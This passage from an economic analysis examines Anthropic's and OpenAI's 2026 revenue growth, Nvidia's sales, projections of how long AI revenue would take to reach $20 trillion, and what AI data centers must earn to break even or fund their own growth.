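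Growth then slowed sharply in the third quarter, and Anthropic returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth probably slowed more during the quarter than the 47% increase in revenue suggests. The quarter's revenue corresponds to $68 billion a year. With steady growth of 47% a quarter, the run rate would have reached about $82 billion by the end of September, but it was only $71 billion. Much of the quarter's increase must have come from growth in late spring and early summer, unless Anthropic calculates its run rate quite differently from its booked revenue.

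*Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October. At that pace, revenue would grow 4.9 times in a year, just below the range that the AI Futures Project assumed in August. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blamed the weak third quarter partly on Anthropic's models, which users liked less than OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. He quoted a bettor who had wagered that Anthropic's run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026 and gave himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning. The run rate started the year at around $9 billion, so he would lose after one more month like October. Anthropic could therefore report another tenfold year even though it has recently been growing at about half that rate.

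Most of Anthropic's growth seems to come from customers it already had. They spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, while total revenue over twelve months rose about thirteenfold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If both figures cover the same customers and period, existing customers supplied roughly 70% of revenue. More than half of the Fortune 500 already spend at least $100,000 a year on Anthropic's products, so further growth among the largest US companies has to come mainly from heavier use. Revenue from heavier use can also fall quickly, because most customers pay for what they use and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

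OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to one person with knowledge of the matter cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Reports of its run rate at the end of September differ. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue at almost $70 billion. OpenAI told investors it was about $50 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. The lower figure fits the quarterly revenue much better, because a company that takes in $10 billion in a quarter and grows by 50% each quarter should end that quarter with a run rate of about $49 billion.

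Since then, growth appears to have stopped. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. These people blamed the shortfall on a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, its latest model. Sales had surged after the release of GPT-6 in September. OpenAI says advertising in ChatGPT is still growing quickly and has reached $3 billion a year, but that is only about 6% of the run rate.

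The two flat months suggest that customers respond to how good a model is compared with its rivals and can shift their spending within weeks, though two months are weak evidence about the 2030s. OpenAI gained momentum in the third quarter while Anthropic slowed, and the reverse happened in October. These shifts are another reason to look at the two companies' combined revenue.

The sum of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is only approximate, because the two companies count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic includes those sales in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Customers therefore spend somewhat more on OpenAI's models than it reports as revenue, and Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks. The sum also leaves out what Google, Microsoft and other companies earn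 from AI.

Nvidia's growth has not slowed. Revenue rose 20% in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to the company, and $107.6 billion of it came from the data center business. Sales to hyperscalers grew 71% in a year, while sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses almost tripled to $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia has also committed to buying $203 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity for its fiscal year ending in January 2028, compared with an annualized cost of sales of about $117 billion in the latest quarter. It therefore seems to be preparing for considerably higher sales in 2027, although some of the increase will pay for more expensive memory.

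### How Erdil's expectation has fared

Nvidia's revenue can now be used for a first test of the three paths Erdil considered. Starting from about $160 billion in early 2025, annualized revenue would have reached roughly $490 billion by autumn 2026 if it had grown at a constant rate, about $430 billion if the growth rate had fallen by 30% per doubling, and $300 billion if it had risen by $20 billion each quarter. It actually reached $463 billion. Erdil was right that constant additions were too pessimistic, but the level of revenue isn't yet enough to tell whether growth is slowing as he expected.

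The latest growth rate seems to fit his projection less well. Nvidia's revenue has more than doubled since early 2025, so if growth were slowing steadily as he projects, it should have fallen to about 60% a year by now. Instead, revenue grew by 103% in the year to October, and its growth in the last quarter was faster than a constant yearly doubling would require. But the internet precedent suggests that the slowdown may come all at once, and a year of rapid growth is little help in predicting when.

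AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than Nvidia's. In April 2025, Erdil estimated that the whole AI industry earned in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and said he would be surprised if its revenue doubled every year for the next eight years. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue alone has since passed $130 billion. Anthropic's revenue has doubled more than ten times since 2023. If its growth rate had fallen 30% with each doubling, it would have almost stopped growing long ago. But it started with only $41 million in revenue, and a small company can multiply its sales many times by winning customers in an existing market. That gets harder when it already sells to most of the largest companies.

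Anthropic's third quarter shows how poorly a single rate of decline can describe revenue growth. Its logarithmic growth rate fell by 57% from one quarter to the next while its revenue rose by only 47%, a steeper decline than even Erdil's linear path. In October, growth returned to about its third-quarter average. Someone estimating the decline from the summer alone would have predicted almost no further growth, while someone using the previous two years would have found no decline at all.

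Erdil admitted to Barnett that he had underestimated the labs' revenue. Anthropic's revenue then jumped from $4.6 billion in a year to $17 billion in a quarter, and it is unclear whether he has changed his estimate of 30% in response.

### How long it would take to reach $20 trillion

If the first doubling takes T years, and the growth rate after each doubling is q times what it was before, then n doublings take

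T × ((1/q)^n − 1) / (1/q − 1) years.

With no slowdown, they take T × n years. Erdil's assumption corresponds to q = 0.7, and constant additions correspond to q = 0.5.

Anthropic's latest run rate is $81 billion and OpenAI's is $50 billion, for a combined $131 billion. Before OpenAI's sales stalled, an optimist might have started from $135 billion, which is 7.2 doublings short of $20 trillion, and assumed a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year. The lower starting point hardly changes the number of doublings, but growth has slowed. OpenAI's reported growth implies revenue of about $6.7 billion in the second quarter, so the two companies' combined revenue rose from $18.3 billion in that quarter to $27 billion in the third, a doubling every 5.4 months. In October, only Anthropic grew, and the combined run rate rose from $121 billion to $131 billion, a doubling every 8.7 months.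 The table also includes Nvidia for comparison with Erdil's original calculation.

| Starting point | First doubling | No slowdown | Growth falls 30% per doubling | Growth halves per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $135 billion, optimistic pace | 4 months | 2.4 years | 9.4 years | 49 years |
| $131 billion, pace of the third quarter | 5.4 months | 3.3 years | 13 years | 68 years |
| $131 billion, pace of October | 8.7 months | 5.3 years | 21 years | 110 years |
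| $463 billion, Nvidia | 11.7 months | 5.3 years | 14 years | 41 years |

With no slowdown, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, about the same date as in Erdil's 2025 constant-growth projection. The October row is the least reliable because it extrapolates decades from one month in which OpenAI had an unpopular new model. On Erdil's assumption, the October forecast is eight years later than the one based on the third quarter.

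The target is just as uncertain. Competition could push the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces, so AI might be able to do all remote work while its sellers earn much less than $20 trillion. Cutting the target to $10 trillion removes one doubling. If growth continues at its third-quarter pace, this shortens the forecast by about five months. With a 30% decline, it cuts four years from a 13-year forecast, because the last doublings are the slowest. Erdil's method is therefore most sensitive to the target in the scenarios he thinks likely.

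The date of full automation matters less for financing than the path of revenue over the next few years. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue must double almost three more times to reach $1 trillion a year. At the third quarter's pace, that would happen in early 2028 if growth doesn't slow, in late 2028 if it slows by 30% with each doubling, and in late 2029 if it halves with each doubling. At October's pace, the dates are early 2029, early 2030 and late 2031. All these dates fall within four years of each other, though the same forecasts differ by half a century on when revenue would reach $20 trillion.

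Even after reaching $1 trillion, revenue would have to keep doubling every year for compute to keep growing at its old rate. On Erdil's assumption, starting from the third quarter's pace, revenue would stop doubling every year at around $1 trillion, near the end of 2028, close to when Nesov expects spending to hit its ceiling. Starting from October's pace instead, this would happen at about $260 billion, in the summer of 2027.

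## How much partly automated work can earn

AI revenue can keep doubling only as long as customers keep finding work worth paying AI companies to do. While people still do most of the work, AI could plausibly earn about $500 billion a year, nearly four times the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI. That figure is very rough, and other reasonable assumptions give anything from less than today's revenue to several trillion dollars.

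### A three-factor estimate

When customers use AI in place of paid work, the sellers' revenue is

revenue = wages for tasks within AI's reach × share of that work AI does × share of the replaced wages that sellers keep

The last factor is effectively a price. If a task used to cost $100 in wages and the customer now pays $25 for AI to do it, the sellers receive a quarter of the former wage cost and the customer saves $75. The sellers include everyone who gets part of the payment, from the app maker to the model developer, the cloud company and the chip maker.

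Erdil estimates that employers pay roughly $20 trillion a year for remote work. If AI could do all of this work but actually does 10% of it, and AI sellers receive a quarter of the wages it replaces, they earn $500 billion a year. The table shows how this figure changes under different assumptions.

| Wages for tasks in reach | Share AI does | Share sellers keep | Revenue per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
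| $20 trillion | 10% | 25% | $500 billion |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 25% | $250 billion |
| $20 trillion | 30% | 25% | $1.5 trillion |
| $20 trillion | 10% | 5% | $100 billion |
| $20 trillion | 30% | 50% | $3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | 5% | 10% | $50 billion |

Current revenue is weak evidence of how much partly automated work can earn. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, or 1% of the remote wage bill. That revenue could come from AI doing 4% of remote work for a quarter of the wages, or 20% of it for a twentieth. In the first case, most of the work is still available to automate at a good price. In the second, buyers already keep nearly all the value, and sellers have less room to grow.

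The factors also affect each other. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, noted in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026) that a million additional software engineers would lower software engineers' wages. If AI lowers wages, customers would pay less for AI that replaces workers. Partial automation can also save time without saving wages. If AI saves each employee an hour a day, the employer still pays the same salaries, and the gain depends on what employees do with the hour.

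AI could earn the $500 billion while charging far less than human wages. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. To earn $500 billion a year, each agent would have to bring in $2,900 to $15,000, or about $0.30 to $1.70 an hour if it ran continuously. The main difficulty is finding enough useful work for that many agents.

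### If models stopped improving

Nesov uses $100 billion a year as a reference point for a winning AI company's revenue if AI stays mildly useful to everyone. If AI gets much better, he instead uses some part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars.

Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is already close to Nesov's lower anchor. That suggests either that its growth will soon end or that AI has become more than mildly useful. The anchor may also be too low, since You and Bye put the annual revenue of the world's largest firms in the hundreds of billions. Nesov thought a single AI company could settle into spending $200 billion every two years on five gigawatts of data centers, including $140 billion for computing hardware. By reusing the buildings and power supply, it might slowly reach ten gigawatts in the 2030s. But spending $100 billion a year on data centers would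 use up all the revenue at his lower anchor, leaving nothing for staff or electricity.

You and Bye are more optimistic about what today's technology could earn. They argue that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have barely started using them. If combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027, they expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if capabilities stop improving then. They base this on their judgment about adoption rather than a quantitative model.

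In the three-factor estimate, better models mainly increase the number of tasks AI can do, while adoption raises the share of those tasks that it does. The history of OpenAI by You and Bye shows how these effects combine. The company reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect on sales. Its run rate passed $1 billion in 2023, then growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents set off a similar burst of growth around the end of 2025. If no comparable advance follows, revenue could level off once most programmers use these agents heavily. The main uncertainty is how many such advances remain. Programming may have been an unusually easy case, because programmers can test the output quickly and already work entirely on computers.

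### Income that replaces no wages

Some AI revenue has little to do with anyone's job. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said consumers and businesses each supplied about half of its revenue, according to The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*. If that still holds, consumers bring in about $25 billion a year. With a billion users, that is $25 per user, including those who pay nothing. Raising it to $100 would add $75 billion a year, which is large for OpenAI but small compared with the sums in the table.

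Friar also expects income from shopping, licensing and outcome-based pricing, in which a customer pays for a result such as a successful drug, but *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives no amounts for these. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms, which make money from AI through both advertising and cloud services, earn only about 10% as much from it as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This is some evidence of how much advertising and other indirect sources can earn, but it is weak evidence about richer countries, where consumers and advertisers can pay more.

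AI can also generate income that pays for chips but that companies don't report as AI revenue. Third-party estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 ran the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. If better recommendations keep people on Instagram longer, Meta reports the extra income as advertising sales. An estimate based only on AI subscriptions and model access therefore understates what the industry can spend on compute. But this money mostly goes to companies that already have large advertising businesses, and much of it predates the current boom.

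### What customers are willing to pay

Businesses will not keep paying more for AI than they gain from it, and there is little good evidence on how much they gain. Otto (2026), in *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update*, calls AI's effect on productivity an open question and expects further adoption to depend on cheaper inference, more accurate output and proof that AI improves results at scale.

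Dylan Patel believes that customers keep most of the value. He thinks the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from Anthropic's models than Anthropic earns in profit from selling them. He also cited Meta, which can use the models to improve its advertising algorithms. If he is right, AI companies could charge these customers much more. But he gave no figures, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast on which he was speaking. Trading and online advertising are also unusually good uses of AI because, unlike in most office work, a slightly better prediction can make money immediately on a huge volume of transactions.

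Rising spending is better evidence than either opinion. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, and it is hard to believe they were all experimenting. People also seem to use AI more over time. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. However, many of them pay nothing, and companies tend to publish flattering statistics.

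Most of Otto's total for "AI-exposed revenue" at 58 US companies, $1.354 trillion in 2026, comes from chips, servers and cloud capacity, and the same dollar can appear more than once when one company on the list buys from another. The total therefore doesn't measure what customers will pay for AI's work.

### Competition and scarce compute

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much of the value sellers can keep. The best ones have trailed closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A customer who doesn't need the newest model can wait a few months and then pay little more than the cost of running the chips. Todd therefore expects AI prices to be below the value of the work, though he still considers revenue the hardest measure of usefulness to manipulate (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).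 The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI.

Despite this, the leading developers' profit margins have risen. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, estimates that Anthropic's gross margin rose from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% in 2026 for its Fable models. Four months of progress is apparently worth a large premium to customers. They may not always pay it, because once a cheap model can reliably handle a routine task such as sorting invoices, a smarter one adds little.

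Open-weight models are free to download, but running them requires paying for chips, which have become more expensive. A one-year H100 rental cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 newer chips, roughly twice the spot price.

Dwarkesh Patel uses the Alchian–Allen effect to explain why expensive chips make the best model more attractive. Under this effect, buyers tend to prefer better goods when the same fixed cost is added to good and bad ones. Suppose the best model finishes a task in one hour of chip time, and a free open-weight model needs two. When chips cost $2 an hour, the best model saves the customer $2, so its developer can charge up to $2 extra. At $20 an hour, the developer can charge up to $20 extra, even though neither model has improved.

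Dwarkesh Patel estimates that in the extreme case, an H100 able to do all the work of a software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price. He acknowledges that ten million such chips might push down the value of engineering, but thinks specialization and innovation could keep it high, as economists generally believe they do with skilled immigration. One reader replied that AI can replace labor at close to that price only in work done entirely on computers. A drug developer, for instance, still has to wait for human trials, however quickly AI designs the drug.

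Chip prices could also fall. Dwarkesh Patel mentions a bet that the economist Julian Simon won against Paul Ehrlich, who had expected a group of commodities to become more expensive by 1990. Patel doubts that compute will become cheaper in the same way, because chip production responds slowly to demand and buyers have few substitutes. That seems right for the next few years, but less so for the 2030s as a whole.

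Scarcity does not necessarily help finance more compute, because suppliers can raise their prices too, as memory makers already have. Dylan Patel says computing capacity usually costs $10–15 million per megawatt a year, while SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million.

### When lower prices raise revenue

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Customers must use five times as much of Luna, or 1.25 times as much of Terra, for revenue from that model to stay the same. More generally,

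new revenue = old revenue × (new price / old price)^(1 − ε)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is 1.5, an 80% price cut multiplies revenue by 2.2. If it is 0.5, revenue falls by more than half. A customer with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it buys five times as much and pays the same amount. If many companies cap their budgets, price cuts will increase the use of AI without bringing in more money.

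In the three-factor estimate, doing more remote work can make up for only so large a price cut. Suppose sellers earn 25% of the wages AI replaces and AI does 10% of remote work, which brings in $500 billion. After an 80% price cut, they earn only 5% of those wages, so AI would have to do half of all remote work to bring in the same amount. With a cut of more than 90%, even doing all of it would bring in less than $500 billion. Revenue could then stay at that level only if customers found new work for AI that nobody was paying people to do. OpenAI argues that they will, because more work becomes worth doing when intelligence gets cheaper. For example, a small shop might pay $1 for AI to review a contract that it would never take to a lawyer. This is plausible, but such jobs are worth less to customers than the ones they were already willing to pay people to do.

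A developer also needs enough compute to serve the extra demand. OpenAI says its engineering work with GPT-5.6 Sol cut serving costs by 20% and separately made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. Together, these gains would let the same chips serve about 1.4 times as many customers, not five times. Unless OpenAI had idle chips or found larger savings elsewhere, it probably now earns less from each chip that runs Luna. Its total revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, but it also released GPT-6 in September, so the increase is weak evidence of the price cuts' effect.

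Greater efficiency can reduce revenue when customers pay by the token. In one of OpenAI's tests, better handling of context nearly tripled Sol's score on a set of puzzles and cut its output tokens to one sixth. A customer paying by the token would get a better result for much less money. If the developer charged for completed work instead, it could keep some of that gain until a competitor offered the same result for less.

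### Revenue per chip

In April 2025, Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip in the world, roughly the same as world output per person. He said this figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much more capable. He did not expect it to rise dramatically until AI had automated the whole economy, and said a fall before 2030 would not surprise him.

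Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in more revenue. Higher revenue probably also led to more compute, since a company with more revenue can rent more.

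New chips do more calculations with the same power, so revenue per H100 equivalent fell over those years. The table uses the year-end chip estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figures for October 2026 assume that both companies' compute is growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI expected in May.

| Company | Date | Run rate | H100 equivalents | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
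| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | end of 2023 | $2 billion | 103,000 | $19,000 |
| OpenAI | end of 2024 | $6 billion | 386,000 | $16,000 |
| OpenAI | end of 2025 | $20 billion | 1.74 million | $11,000 |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | $50 billion | about 5.5 million | $9,000 |
| Anthropic | end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.19 million | $8,000 |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | $81 billion | about 3.8 million | $21,000 |
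| Both | end of 2025 | $29 billion | 2.93 million | $10,000 |
| Both | October 2026 | $131 billion | about 9.3 million | $14,000 |

Revenue per chip at the two companies was therefore still about $10,000 at the end of 2025 and rose by roughly 40% in 2026. All of the increase came from Anthropic. The 2026 figures are uncertain. Combined revenue per chip would be $18,000 if compute grew threefold a year, or $12,000 if it grew fivefold. The figures also somewhat overstate the gap between the companies, because they count sales through cloud companies differently. Still, Anthropic's accounts support the overall picture, with revenue rising from about 9 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in 2023 to about $1.70 in the third quarter of 2026.

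Worldwide revenue per chip, which is what Erdil measured, shows no sign of increasing. Erdil's observation has held up reasonably well for the industry as a whole, though poorly for its most successful company. About 16 million H100 equivalents were probably in operation at the end of 2025. If this number is tripling every year, it reached 28 million by June 2026, when Exponential View estimated generative AI revenue at about $175 billion, or about $6,000 per chip. The true figure is higher because many of these chips run recommendation systems and other software whose income is not in the $175 billion.

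Dylan Patel's figures look much higher because they cover only the compute that serves customers. In a March 2026 interview, his estimates of Anthropic's costs implied revenue of about $15 million a year per megawatt of inference capacity. By August, he put it at $30–40 million for the leading developers and as high as $50 million for Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had about nine gigawatts at the end of October, so they earned a little under $15 million per megawatt across all their compute, roughly what he says a megawatt costs to rent. If 40% of their compute serves customers, as he estimates, each megawatt of inference capacity earned about $36 million, which is within his August range.

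He expects revenue to reach $70–80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, perhaps more, if developers can keep releasing their best models. Safety rules or restrictions on releases could keep revenue below that level, because cheaper models would catch up with the models on sale. He also expects both companies to move compute from customers to research, which would hold down revenue per chip even if inference became more profitable.

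Higher margins can offset slower growth in compute only briefly. Dwarkesh Patel considered what Anthropic would need to keep growing revenue tenfold a year while its compute only triples. If chip rents and the share of compute used for inference stayed the same, revenue per unit of compute would have to rise 3.3-fold. At a gross margin of 80%, revenue is 5 times the cost of inference. That ratio would have to rise to almost 17, a margin of about 94%. He thinks that sounds crazy, and even if Anthropic managed it once, it could hardly repeat it the next year.

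If each H100 equivalent brings in $14,000 a year, Anthropic and OpenAI would need about 36 million of them to earn $500 billion a year, nearly four times as many as they have now. They could have that many by late 2027 if their compute keeps growing fourfold a year. If yearly revenue per H100 equivalent falls back to $10,000, they would need 50 million.

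## What a data center must earn

AI data centers worth $1 trillion need to bring in roughly $500 billion a year to repay their investors. If revenue alone also had to pay for doubling the value of the hardware every year, they would need about $2 trillion a year. An AI company can therefore be profitable and still depend on investors for most of its growth.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best evidence on costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers cost Anthropic 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and marketing and fees to cloud companies and other partners cost another 19 cents. Compute for training, research and the company's own use of Claude cost at least 36 cents. That left at most 30 cents for staff and everything else, and Anthropic made an operating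 loss of 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's latest detailed accounts are for 2025. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) published figures from audited documents that he says the Financial Times verified. The table uses the breakdown in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

| Cents per dollar of revenue | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
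| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 15 | 57 |
| Sales, marketing and partner fees | 19 | 44 |
| Research, staff and everything else | 70 | 159 |
| Operating loss | 4 | 160 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because margins have changed so quickly. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was minus 94% in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. In late 2025, the company hoped to reach 77% by 2028, but it reached 85% in the first half of 2026. PitchBook (2026) also underestimated the margin, which it inferred from compute data to be about 44% in the second quarter.

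Part of this improvement came from Anthropic ordering much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its bill stayed the same when demand exceeded expectations. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra, because Anthropic had run short of capacity and had to buy more at short notice. Short-term deals accounted for $5.0 billion of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors this compute costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

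Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its margin was 15%, down from 19%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, Nolan reports. Anthropic expects to use even more short-term compute in the near future, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Margins could recover when cheaper long-term capacity arrives, but Anthropic will have to pay for that capacity whether or not customers want it.

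OpenAI had the same problem a year earlier. Its inference costs quadrupled in 2025, partly because it had to buy expensive capacity on short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, below its 46% target. By the first quarter of 2026, its gross margin had recovered to 39%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

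OpenAI is still losing more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. In the first quarter, it lost about $7 billion, or $1.22 per dollar of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and some other items, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. In the third quarter, it lost about $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), which calculated the loss using a margin from one newspaper and revenue from another. If these numbers are right, the loss per dollar of revenue shrank slightly while the total loss grew by more than half.

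Net losses are a poor guide to whether AI companies can pay for data centers. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Over the same period, its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash.

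### Profitable models and growing losses

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model, which earns $2 billion the next year after the costs of serving and selling it. The model has doubled the developer's money. But in the same year the developer trains a successor for $4 billion, so the company loses $2 billion. A year later, the successor earns $8 billion and the next model costs $16 billion, for a loss of $8 billion. More generally,

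profit in a year = last year's training cost × (earnings per dollar of training − growth factor of training cost)

Each model here brings in $2 of revenue for every dollar spent training it, so the company loses money as long as its training budget more than doubles each year. If it then holds that budget at $16 billion, it brings in $32 billion the following year and makes a profit of $16 billion.

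Early in 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion of cash that year, $57 billion in 2027 and $85 billion in 2028, then less in 2029, and to generate $39 billion of cash in 2030. Of the $665 billion it planned to spend on training and running models, nearly $440 billion was for training. At the start of 2025, it had expected to burn only $11 billion in 2028. Its revenue forecasts rose over the same period, so the increase in expected cash burn must be mainly because its spending plans grew faster.

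No developer publishes accounts for individual models, so it is hard to check whether models earn back what they cost to develop. Anthropic's probably do. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's total operating expenses for 2025, including research, at $12.65 billion. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left after the costs of serving customers, marketing and partner fees. This is only a rough test, because some of the revenue came from models that Anthropic developed in 2026. OpenAI fails the same test for 2025, when serving customers and sales cost slightly more than its entire revenue, leaving nothing to cover research. That result may be too harsh, because some of the sales spending will have won customers who pay for years.

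A developer could stop training new models and keep selling its current one. But open-weight models are only about four months behind, so it would soon have to cut prices or lose customers. Much of a single company's research spending is therefore a cost of staying in business. If investors stopped funding developers' losses, all developers would have to cut research at once, and each could do so without falling far behind the others. The industry could then become profitable quite quickly, but compute would grow more slowly.

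### Two conditions

The revenue that AI hardware has to earn depends on five quantities:

- K is the current value of the hardware, including chips, buildings and power equipment.
- d is depreciation, the share of that value lost each year.
- r is the yearly return that investors require.
- g is the yearly growth in the value of the hardware.
- m is the share of revenue left after all costs except hardware, such as staff, sales and electricity.

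If yearly revenue is R, then mR is available for hardware. To break even, investors have to recover the value that the hardware loses, dK, and earn their return, rK. So they need

R = K(r + d) / m.

To pay for growth from revenue alone, the owner has to replace the lost value, dK, and add new hardware worth gK. This requires

R = K(g + d) / m.

With K at $1 trillion, d at 20%, r at 10% and m at 60%, break-even revenue is 0.3 / 0.6, or $0.5 trillion a year. Doubling the value of the hardware in a year requires g to be 100% and revenue to reach 1.2 / 0.6, or $2 trillion. The second condition also assumes that shareholders leave all the money in the business.

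The formulas differ only in r and g. An industry that just breaks even can pay for growth of 10% a year, the return its investors require in this example. For faster growth, outsiders have to contribute K(g − r), even if every data center earns exactly what its owners hoped for. That contribution is $0.9 trillion in the first year of doubling and $1.8 trillion in the second.

Doubling compute costs less than the original hardware did, because new chips provide more compute per dollar. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as a year ago and nothing breaks, doubling the compute of hardware bought for $1 trillion a year ago would cost about $0.71 trillion and require $1.2 trillion in revenue. But compute at the frontier has been more than doubling each year. Increasing compute 3.5-fold in a year would cost $1.8 trillion and require about $3 trillion in revenue.

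A margin of 60% is optimistic but no longer far-fetched. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute were 45% of its revenue, or 33% without the donation charges, leaving 55 to 67% for compute. Some of that covers electricity and staff at the data centers it rents, so the share left for hardware is a few points lower. OpenAI was far below this level in 2025. Its cost of revenue and its research payments to Microsoft totaled about $18 billion. Even if all of that was for compute, its other expenses were almost $16 billion, more than its revenue of $13 billion. These other expenses probably included some compute from other suppliers, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

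Under the same assumptions, Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center, which costs $38 billion to build, has to support revenue of $19 billion a year to break even. Anthropic and OpenAI together earned a little under $15 billion per gigawatt in October 2026. If 60% of that went to hardware, it would cover depreciation and leave investors a return of about 3%.

Revenue per gigawatt differs greatly between the two companies. If their roughly nine gigawatts are divided in proportion to their estimated chips, Anthropic earns about $22 billion per gigawatt and OpenAI about $9 billion. That would put Anthropic above the break-even level and OpenAI at less than half of it. The capacity estimates are rough, but only very large errors would put OpenAI ahead. Both companies are far below the $76 billion per gigawatt they would need to double the value of their hardware every year from revenue.

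### How long chips last

*Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), reports that owners usually expect AI chips to last four to six years. Buildings last about 20 years and power infrastructure 25 or more. The table applies these lifetimes to $1 trillion of newly built data centers to show how much the dispute over chip lifetimes matters. It assumes that 60% of the cost is chips and other computing hardware, 25% power and cooling, and 15% land and buildings, the split in McKinsey's *The cost of compute*. The required return is still 10% and the margin 60%.

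| Chip life | Yearly depreciation of the whole data center | Revenue to break even | Revenue to double hardware value each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 21.8% | $530 billion | $2.03 trillion |
| 4 years | 16.8% | $450 billion | $1.95 trillion |
| 5 years | 13.8% | $400 billion | $1.90 trillion |
| 6 years | 11.8% | $360 billion | $1.86 trillion |
| 7 years | 10.3% | $340 billion | $1.84 trillion |

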